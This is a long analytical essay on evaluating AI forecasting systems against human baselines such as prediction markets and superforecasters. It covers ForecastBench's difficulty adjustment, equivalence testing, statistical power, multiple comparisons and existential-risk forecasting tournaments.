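The best evidence on whether markets beat other ways of combining judgements comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned people to trade or to state probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) covers more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than teams' forecasts after the researchers weighted and recalibrated them. The teams' advantage was greatest at the start of long questions, when money is tied up for longest.

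The traders in that study bought and sold only among themselves, and the study left out superforecasters. Atanasov and colleagues removed both limitations, using 136 questions from the fourth season.

| Forecasters | Method | Number of people | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Market | 122 | 0.173 |
| Superforecasters | Team forecasts | 139 | 0.156 |
| Others | Market | 404 | 0.215 |
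| Others | Team forecasts | 430 | 0.203 |

The difference between markets and teams was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the difference between superforecasters and others was large (p < 0.001). The comparison between the two groups of superforecasters is less reliable because most returning superforecasters chose which method to use. Still, a market of 122 proven forecasters did much better than one with more than three times as many unproven forecasters. A claim that an AI beat the market therefore means little unless readers know who was trading.

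Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked 535 prediction market participants to state how likely they thought an event was before each trade. Over 113 questions, the market price scored 0.227 and the stated beliefs, after weighting and adjustment, scored 0.210 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The average of the two also scored 0.210, but it improved on the price much more consistently, doing better on 85% of the questions (p = 0.004). The traders evidently had information that the market price didn't reflect.

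All these markets used play money, so they may be a poor guide to large exchanges such as Polymarket, where people risk real money. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, a test by Good Judgment of its own superforecasters, compares their forecasts with Polymarket's on 25 interest rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126 (lower is better). The superforecasters were also ahead on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because forecasts of the same meeting on consecutive days are nearly identical.

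The 25 meetings aren't independent either, because the same jump in energy prices can surprise several central banks at once. If the gaps between the two sides' scores had a correlation of 0.3 across meetings, the average gap over all 25 would be about as reliable as an average over three independent meetings.

Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the result and in which comparisons it publishes. Still, the result fits the Project's experiments, and together they suggest that a good team forecasts at least as well as a market. An evaluator with access to both should use both.

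### Accuracy and profit

An AI can beat a market by making smaller errors over a whole set of questions, or by making money on questions it chooses. For one kind of trader the two are equivalent. If the cautious trader in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model buys the ideal number of contracts, their wealth becomes

$$y\,\frac{q}{\pi}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad y\,\frac{1-q}{1-\pi}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

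Each bet multiplies the trader's money by the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. Ignoring fees, a trader who bets this way on every question in turn ends up richer exactly when their total logarithmic score is better than the market's.

Real traders can skip questions. For example, nine out of ten contracts might cost 50 cents each and have a true chance of 50%, but an AI puts each at 60%. The tenth might cost 20 cents and have a true chance of 40%, which the AI gets right.

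| | Result |
|---|---|
| Market's expected Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.253 |
| AI's expected Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.258 |
| Typical change in the AI's money if it bets on all ten | −8% |
| Typical change if it bets only on the tenth | +11% |

The AI is less accurate than the market and would normally lose money if it bet on every question. It makes a profit if it bets only when it disagrees with the price by at least 15 points. An investor would be happy with this AI, but a minister who asked it about one of the nine questions it didn't bet on would get a worse answer than the market's.

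Speed can also produce profit. If a court announces a ruling at noon, a program that reads it within two seconds can buy at 50 cents before the price reaches 98 cents. By midnight, when the Project recorded its market prices, the program's forecast would match the market price, so both would receive the same score for the day.

Market earnings also depend more on luck than Brier scores do. A single large bet can decide a trader's earnings for the year, whereas a Brier score limits how much any one question can count. Atanasov and colleagues found that the correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.20 for market earnings and 0.38 for forecasting scores. Earnings still carry some information about skill. When the Project moved its top 2% of traders into superforecaster teams, those traders did about as well as people it had selected for accurate forecasts.

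### From $35 to $1.94 million

In the best-known case of an AI forecaster making a profit, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the American exchange Kalshi. The Hindustan Times reports that this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

The money grew about 55,000-fold, which is nearly sixteen doublings. If a million people each bet $35 on a fair coin toss and kept betting everything they had, about 15 would win sixteen times in a row. Journalists would interview those 15 and never hear of the others. This is survivorship bias, and one would expect to find it near the top of an exchange's all-time list.

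The developer's profit was almost certainly not just luck. Astral Codex Ten explains that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, including many too small to be worth a person's time. A profit from thousands of small, separate bets is much harder to attribute to luck than one from sixteen large bets. But the number of markets and the small size of many of them also make the profit weaker evidence of superior judgement on any given question. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were arriving.

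FutureSearch came fifth in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and Preseen did not finish in the top five. Yet Preseen's developer earned a percentage return hundreds of thousands of times higher than that of FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which had grown by only 6% since June. FutureSearch's portfolio started at $100,000, and in a small market it is far easier to double $35 than $100,000.

A developer offering profit as evidence should announce the account before trading begins, publish every trade, including those in accounts that failed, and say who chose the bets. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer "used AI tools" to make the money, which leaves room for much human judgement. To support a claim about accuracy with profit, the developer would also need to log the AI's probabilities on questions where it decided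 not to bet.

### When an AI copies the price

An AI can do as well as a prediction market by repeating the market's price. ForecastBench includes a recent price in the prompt for its market questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all other models on those questions, although several newer models had entered. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market's price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

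Dominus analysed runs in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the market price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50, the models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned about 71. So nearly all of these models' apparent skill came from the market price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

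The operators already publish a separate ranking of models that don't see the price. Hiding the price works less well for systems that can search the web, since they can look up a newer price than the one left out of the prompt. Dominus also points out that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove the model copied it, because good forecasters often agree. An evaluator can write questions that no market covers or block the exchanges' websites, though news articles also quote their prices.

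Another approach is to let the AI see the price and ask what it adds. Average the AI's forecast $f$ with the price $\pi$. By the identity for pooled forecasts, the squared error of the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{AI's squared error} + \text{price's squared error}\big) - \tfrac{1}{4}(f-\pi)^2 .$$

Over a set of questions, the average of the AI's forecast $f$ and the market price $\pi$ beats the price alone whenever the AI's Brier score is worse than the price's by less than half the mean of $(f-\pi)^2$. If the AI only copies the price, then $f = \pi$ and averaging improves nothing. In the ten-contract example, the AI is less accurate than the market, with a score of 0.258 against 0.253, but averaging the two forecasts gives 0.252, so the AI's forecasts contain information that the price lacks. Dana and colleagues' study of stated beliefs is a model for this kind of test. The evaluator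 should use the price from the moment the AI answers, because otherwise the AI may get credit for a newer price it has looked up.

### AI traders in the human baseline

Until recently, an evaluator could treat a market price as a summary of what people thought. By October 2026, AI use was inundating Kalshi and Polymarket, according to The Straits Times. A founder of Mantic, another forecasting company, told the newspaper that some customers use its AI when deciding on trades. Preseen's other founder expects AI systems to dominate such exchanges soon. Both men sell AI forecasts and have reason to overstate AI's influence, and neither gave a figure for its share of trading.

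Under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula, the market price moves toward the AI traders' estimate as their share of the money grows. Suppose the human traders put an event's probability at 50% and the AI traders put it at 70%. If the AIs control 20% of the money, the price is 54 cents. If their winnings raise that share to 60%, the price is 62 cents, so the "human" baseline has moved by eight points even though no person has changed their mind.

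When AI systems trade in a prediction market, another AI's performance against the market price is hard to interpret. An AI that matches the price may be matching other systems built on the same language model. If those systems have made the price more accurate, the AI may already be better than the human traders. An AI that beats the price has beaten a mixture of people and machines, and the evaluator can't tell which of them made the errors it exploited.

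The simplest remedy is to call the price a market baseline rather than a human baseline. The price is still a sensible standard for someone who only wants the best forecast available. An evaluator who needs to compare an AI with people could use prices from before AI systems traded, but a recent model may have learned from its training data how those questions turned out. Asking people for their own probabilities before they see the price avoids both problems if they don't consult an AI.

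Another option is to ban automated trading and AI advice in a closed market, like the one the Good Judgment Project ran for its 122 superforecasters. The organiser would have to recruit the traders and enforce the ban, which would remove much of the speed and low cost that make markets attractive. On a public exchange, the evaluator can at least record the price before the system under test or its developer trades, because in a thin market their trades could push the baseline towards the AI's forecast.

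## Testing people and AI on equal terms

A well-chosen baseline can still mislead if the people and the AI take different tests. An AI that answers easier questions, or the same questions a week later, can outscore better forecasters. This is hard to avoid even on ForecastBench, which its operators call the only AI forecasting benchmark that includes superforecasters. The AI systems now leading it have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered.

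### ForecastBench's questions and its 2024 survey

Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. By October 2025 each set had 500 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Half are data questions, which are built from templates and draw on sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and a database of riots and armed conflicts. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December. Forecasters answer each data question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

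The other half are market questions, which the operators take from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score averages the scores on the two halves, so the market questions count for half of it even though far fewer forecasts on them have resolved.

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 of these questions to two groups of people. They recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 questions to answer alone. About halfway through, they let the superforecasters see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer extra questions. The other group was 500 members of the public, recruited through Prolific and Facebook, who each had an hour for 20 questions. The researchers gave each group's median forecast a Brier score (lower is better).

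| Forecaster | Data questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

All three had answered the same questions by the same deadline, and the superforecasters' lead over the model was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But surveys of superforecasters are expensive, and the operators haven't published a second one. Newer AI systems have answered newer questions, which may be easier or harder than the July 2024 ones.

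### How difficulty adjustment works

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the operators estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores to account for it. For market questions, they measure difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market price.

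The operators average these adjusted scores, then add the average difficulty of all the market questions to return to the ordinary Brier scale. Finally they convert the result to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100 .$$

Perfect forecasts score 100, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 50. Dominus traced the calculation through the benchmark's published code and data, as of 11 August 2026.

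| Market questions | Superforecaster median | Cassi AI's system |
|---|---|---|
| Average adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0220 |
| 95% interval | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| After adding the average difficulty (0.0769) | 0.0596 | 0.0549 |
| Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' index on these questions had been 80.3 in April. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but the average difficulty had risen by more than a third as new questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. A reader who compared the April and August indexes would think the superforecasters had got worse.

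Data questions have no market price, so the operators use a statistical model. It treats the squared error of forecaster $i$ on question $q$ as the sum of a part that belongs to the forecaster, a part that belongs to the question, and noise:

$$(f_{iq} - o_q)^2 = a_i + d_q + \varepsilon_{iq} .$$

The operators choose the values of $a_i$ and $d_q$ that best fit all the forecasts and rank forecasters by $a_i$. This works if a chain of shared questions connects the forecasters. The scores in this example are invented.

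| Questions from | Superforecasters | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.12 | 0.14 | | |
| 2025 | | 0.20 | 0.17 | |
| 2026 | | | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Model C's raw score is 0.03 better than the superforecasters', but they answered different questions. On the questions each pair shared, Model A scored 0.02 worse than the superforecasters, Model B scored 0.03 better than Model A, and Model C scored 0.01 better than Model B. Adding these differences puts Model C 0.02 ahead of the superforecasters.

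The answer depends on A being as good in 2025 as it was in 2024. Suppose A's knowledge had gone out of date, which made its score on the 2025 questions 0.02 worse. Then B was only 0.01 better than A was in 2024, and C's lead over the superforecasters disappears. Dominus reports that the operators guard against this by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cut-off. Each link also adds random error, so the comparison gets less certain as the chain grows. When GPT-4.5 led the AI systems in October 2025, the institute acknowledged that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions, and that the comparison relied entirely on the models in between.

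Good Judgment is therefore right that the two sides answered different questions, but the operators have tested the score adjustment they use to correct for this. In simulations where they knew each forecaster's true skill, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked the real market data for a bias in favour of people who happened to get more uncertain questions, since forecasters tend to do better against the price when the price is uncertain. Correcting for the mix of questions moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The adjustment seems sound for market questions, and the main weakness of the comparison on those questions is that only 57 of the superforecasters' have resolved.

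### What the institute found in July 2026

Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters it, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found this system statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). It was also the first named system to rank above their median on market questions. Two entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14) were also indistinguishable from the superforecasters by this test. In a preliminary ranking on data questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

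This was earlier than most people had expected. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

The institute cautions that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the intervals for many entries overlap substantially. The test can also still measure large improvements, because the superforecasters are only a reference point and an AI could do much better than they did.

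### Good Judgment's other objections

Only new human forecasts can answer Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecaster baseline dates from 2024. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by 5 December. Good Judgment says another round of the same kind would "merely reset the clock", but for a few months it would also let readers compare people and current AI systems on the same questions, without adjusting for difficulty.

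The company also thinks that the questions favour machines. It describes some of the market questions as data questions "in market clothing", such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute reports results for market and data questions separately, but the market results still include questions like these. According to Dominus, half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders regard them as nearly settled. A separate score for questions priced between, say, 20% and 80% would better measure performance on contested questions. Parity on the benchmark also may not extend to other kinds of question. Staff at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

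Good Judgment's third complaint is that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". The group stage in the 2024 survey partly addresses this, but it lasted only four or five days, and questions received eight forecasts on average and sometimes only three. Superforecasters in the original tournament had a dozen teammates and months to revise. Neither the people nor the AI entries could revise their forecasts after the deadline, but this may have disadvantaged the people more if updating is one of their strengths. The benchmark therefore compares AI with a brief version of the superforecasters' method.

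### Old questions and the "superhuman" claim of 2024

An evaluator can avoid difficulty adjustment by giving a new AI the old questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) took this approach and reported results "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the scores as 0.108 for the AI and 0.111 for the superforecaster median. However, the events in the old questions have already happened, so the AI may come across the answers.

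In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced a forecasting system that it described as superhuman. Its evidence was a test on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The AI's Brier score was 0.0934 and the Metaculus human crowd's was 0.0952 (lower is better).

The AI scored 0.0934 after Platt scaling, which uses past results to stretch or shrink a forecaster's probabilities, much as extremising does. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999 and lost to the crowd. The AI's lead therefore came from a correction that nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts.

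Critics also thought the AI might have seen the answers. Its search tool was supposed to return only articles from before each question's deadline, but Google sometimes misdates pages, and there was confusion over the model's cut-off date. Danny Halawi, one of the creators of ForecastBench, tried the system on different questions and reported informally that he couldn't reproduce the result.

Even a clean test would have been weak evidence, because the lead was only 0.0018. For a lead that small to be statistically significant over 177 questions, the difference between the two sides' squared errors could vary by only about 0.012 from question to question. Forecasting 85% instead of 90% for an event that happens is enough to change the squared error by 0.0125. The baseline was also an open crowd, which Metaculus's own Pro Forecasters were meant to outperform.

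Newer tests on past events take more care. According to Good Judgment's summary, a Financial Times test in July 2026 compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep later information from the AI. The AI did no better than the market, and its written reasons show it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by less than 0.01, but they would have done much worse than the market if the Fed had left rates unchanged. The Fed meets eight times a year, so a test of this length covers little more than a dozen decisions, which is too few to tell whether a forecaster is good or merely bold.

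### Start time, information, effort and pay

When people and AI forecast the same future events, the answers can't have leaked and the scores don't need adjusting for difficulty, but the evaluator still has to decide when each side answers. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents forecasts by experts, AI systems and the Metaculus community side by side. One company's AI made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Bright Line Watch states clearly that the dates differ, but anyone who missed this and ranked the forecasters would give the Metaculus community credit for eight weeks of extra news.

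Much shorter delays can matter when the scores are close. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price that is ten days old by the deadline. Over 3,175 questions, Dominus found that this price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the deadline. Ten days of news therefore improved the score by 0.0076, more than the 0.0047 by which Cassi AI's system led the superforecasters on market questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts over the nine days before the deadline, whereas AI developers receive the questions only 24 hours before it. If many superforecasters finished early, fresher news could explain all of the AI's lead.

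Equal information also means that both sides see the market price or neither does. The superforecasters saw it in 2024. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But in its contests between bots and Pros, Metaculus collected both sides' forecasts before revealing the community's prediction and compared the forecasts that stood at that moment. People typically had one to three days to answer.

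Effort is harder to equalise, because an hour of a person's time has no obvious equivalent in computing. It makes more sense to give each side the time and tools it would have in real use, and to report the cost. By that standard, the public in ForecastBench's survey had very little time, with an hour for 20 questions, or three minutes each, including writing down a reason. By October 2025 the public's median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd, but that result is little evidence of how well ordinary people could do with an afternoon per question.

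People also work harder when they are paid for accuracy. Metaculus pays its Pros so that they give the questions enough attention. The Hindustan Times reports that in the Metaculus Cup that an AI won in September, the human participants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. If 200 people had split the money equally, each would have earned $25 for a season's work. Some competitors care more about their reputation than the prize, but an evaluator who wants to claim that AI beats people at their best should pay them enough to try hard.

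### Whether the people may use AI

People who forecast from home can consult an AI, and an evaluator can't easily stop them. This affects the result, because AI advice seems to help. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Those with an assistant built on a leading model of the time were about a quarter more accurate than a control group whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. The assistant helped even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident and ignore base rates. But the study used only six questions, and the participants weren't superforecasters, who have less room to improve.

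Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the best answer is "Superforecasters plus AI". The company uses AI throughout its work but gives no figures showing that the combination is more accurate than either alone. The claim may well be right, since averaging two forecasters with different errors usually improves accuracy. The benefit would be smaller if the superforecasters mostly adopted the AI's forecast.

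If superforecasters who can use AI beat an AI working alone, the result shows that people still add something, but not that they would win without its help. If they only tie with it, they may have contributed nothing. The best design randomly assigns forecasters to work with or without AI and scores the AI alone on the same questions. Comparing the AI with the unassisted forecasters then shows which has better judgement, while comparing it with the assisted forecasters shows whether it is worth paying for both people and AI.

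The 2024 survey has one advantage over any later one because AI models were then clearly worse than superforecasters, who therefore had little reason to copy them. In a new round, many superforecasters will presumably consult AI systems as good as the ones they are competing with, unless the organisers find a way to prevent it.

### Why "not significantly different" doesn't show parity

*AIA Forecaster* concludes that AI can match or exceed expert forecasters because the AI's results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. This reasoning is common but mistaken. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two sides are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A small or noisy test will rarely reject it even if the sides differ, so on five questions almost any AI would be statistically indistinguishable from the best forecasters in the world.

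A p-value of 0.41 also doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that the two sides are equal, because the calculation assumes they are equal.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true gap $\delta$ between the AI and the people is at least as large as the parity margin $\Delta$ in one direction or the other. The evaluator has to reject this with two one-sided tests, one of $\delta \le -\Delta$ and one of $\delta \ge \Delta$. At the usual 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. A small, noisy evaluation produces a wide interval and fails, so evaluators can no longer claim parity by collecting too little data.

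The July finding on market questions shows the difference. From the intervals that Dominus gives, the standard errors are about 0.0086 for the superforecasters and 0.0089 for Cassi AI's system. They answered separate sets of questions, so the standard error of the gap between them is roughly

$$\sqrt{0.0086^2 + 0.0089^2} \approx 0.0124 .$$

The AI leads by 0.0047, with a 90% interval from a superforecaster lead of 0.016 to an AI lead of 0.025. The institute didn't state how small a gap would count as parity. One natural margin is the 0.015 gap between superforecasters and the public on market questions in 2024. The interval extends beyond that margin in both directions, so an equivalence test using it would fail. On the market questions alone, we can't quite rule out that the AI trails the superforecasters by as much as the public did. The overall comparison also includes the data questions,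 where the evidence for AI is stronger.

The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could pick the smallest one that passes. The margin should depend on how the AI will be used. A newspaper might not care about a difference of two percentage points in a typical forecast, but an insurer that prices thousands of policies would. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the AI could replace the people without loss, they need just one of the two tests, the one that checks that the AI isn't worse by more than the margin.

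### How many questions a fair test needs

The 2026 contests between Metaculus's Pros and bots show how many questions it takes to detect a small gap. In Spring, the bots trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error was about 1.84. The standard error is the question-to-question spread $s$ divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives

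$$s \approx 1.84 \times \sqrt{99} \approx 18 \text{ points}.$$

The gap on a typical question was many times larger than the average gap across questions. If the bots really are 1.25 points worse, a test with 99 questions would detect the difference only about one time in ten.

Researchers usually want a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. The number of questions this requires is

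$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\, s}{\delta}\right)^2 ,$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a true gap of 1.25 points, $n$ is about 1,700. The table assumes the same spread throughout.

| True gap in points | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 30 |
| 5 | About 110 |
| 2.5 | About 420 |
| 1.25 | About 1,700 |
| 0.26 (the gap in Summer 2026) | About 39,000 |

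Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, 1,700 questions would take almost six years, by which time the bots would be entirely different. Showing parity can take fewer questions if the margin is wide. If the two sides are truly equal, an equivalence test with a three-point margin has 80% power with about 320 questions.

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. The 422 forecasts in the 2024 results for data questions came from only about 110 questions, each asked for several dates. Someone who is wrong about a share price 30 days ahead will often be wrong about it 90 days ahead. An evaluator who treats such forecasts as independent will think the result is more certain than it is. Evaluators should use a method that treats each group of related questions as a unit.

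### How testing many systems produces a winner by chance

One superforecaster in the institute's survey warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that 20 AI systems are all exactly as good as the human baseline, and an evaluator tests each at a level that a system of equal skill passes by luck 5% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is

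$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\% .$$

On average, the luckiest of the 20 will also score almost two standard errors above its true level, which would be more than three points in a contest like Metaculus's. Developers can create the same effect by entering many versions of one system. In Spring, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same language model and different search tools, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* attributes the differences in their scores to noise. A company that published only the best of the eleven would appear to have found a better search tool.

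The 64% figure is based on the assumption that each system's luck is independent, but on ForecastBench every AI is compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky in July 2024, many systems would pass them together. The 17 entries ahead of the superforecasters on data questions therefore aren't 17 separate confirmations that AI is better.

Dominus tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters' median, against the market price and corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th smallest with $0.05 \times k / 527$, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. A single outstanding entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass. Cassi AI's system had 0.004 and the superforecasters' median had 0.017, so neither passed. A p-value of 0.004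 would have passed only if at least 43 entries had p-values that low.

Dominus argues that these two results deserve attention even without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. The argument is fair for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's designers chose as the baseline before anyone had a score. It is less convincing for Cassi AI's system, which the institute named because it topped the leaderboard. The August analysis presumably reused many of the questions that had put it there.

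A cleaner test would use separate questions to choose the AI system from those used to score it, as Metaculus does with its bot team. In the new superforecaster round, the institute could name the leading AI system before the superforecasters start, set how close the scores must be to count as parity, and count only the questions in that round.

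## Judging answers when no outcome arrives in time

All of these tests rely on questions whose outcomes become known. Many contested questions won't be settled while anyone still needs the answer, and respected human baselines can differ widely on them. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. An AI system's estimate of 1% would be a third of the specialists' figure and more than twice the superforecasters', and nobody can yet tell which group it should have matched.

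The tournament ran from June to October and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. The organisers counted an outcome as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Participants wrote down their reasons and discussed them in teams, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuading others. By the end, neither group had changed the other's views much, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

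The format may partly explain the failure to agree. In comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that other people's notes often seemed hastily written, and a reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a neutral sample of their professions, since about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

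The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers when probabilities are this low. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples of rare events. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but an evaluator should still put the question to people and AI in exactly the same form.

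Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement. People could compare the forecasts then only if humanity had survived AI, and the superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance while the specialists gave it 97%. Survival is only 1.03 times as likely on the first view as on the second, so it would be almost no evidence for either.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The organisers included short-term questions partly to find out whether the more accurate forecasters shared a view of the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference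 that could easily be due to chance.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Good short-term forecasters held both high and low estimates, so an evaluator can't use their record to decide which estimate to prefer. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless over long periods.

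The 38 questions also weren't a demanding test. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. The two groups tied overall, but not on AI, the subject on which they disagreed most. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
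|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. But the outcomes are far from independent, since one general advance in language models could produce all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that ratio suggests. It also concerns only the speed of AI progress, and someone can expect rapid progress and still think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone.

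### Near-term questions that bear on the large one

An evaluator who can't score answers to the large question may be able to score answers to smaller, related ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions in a later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

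Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a probability $p$ and a near-term event a probability $e$. They would move to $a$ if the event happened and to $b$ if it didn't. To be consistent, they must satisfy

$$p = e\,a + (1-e)\,b ,$$

and the amount by which they expect to change their mind is

$$e\,|a-p| + (1-e)\,|b-p| .$$

In this invented example, both sides give the event a 40% chance.

| | Now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
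|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.04% |

The worried participant expects their estimate to move by 4.8 percentage points, and the sceptic expects theirs to move by about 0.1. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate doubles, but the gap between the two grows from about 20 points to about 26. A question can therefore matter to both sides without bringing their estimates closer. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, which is equivalent to nearly eight independent clues, each twice as likely in the first world.

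Near-term questions may also fail to separate the two sides. Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, so an AI could score better than every person on the near-term questions. But someone still has to decide how much each answer should change the estimate for 2100, and nobody can score that decision. An AI with the best record to 2030 might still misjudge what the near-term answers imply about 2100.

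### Conditional forecasts

An evaluator can score a conditional forecast if its condition comes true, and otherwise cancels the question. Over many such questions, an AI could again prove better than everyone it competed with.

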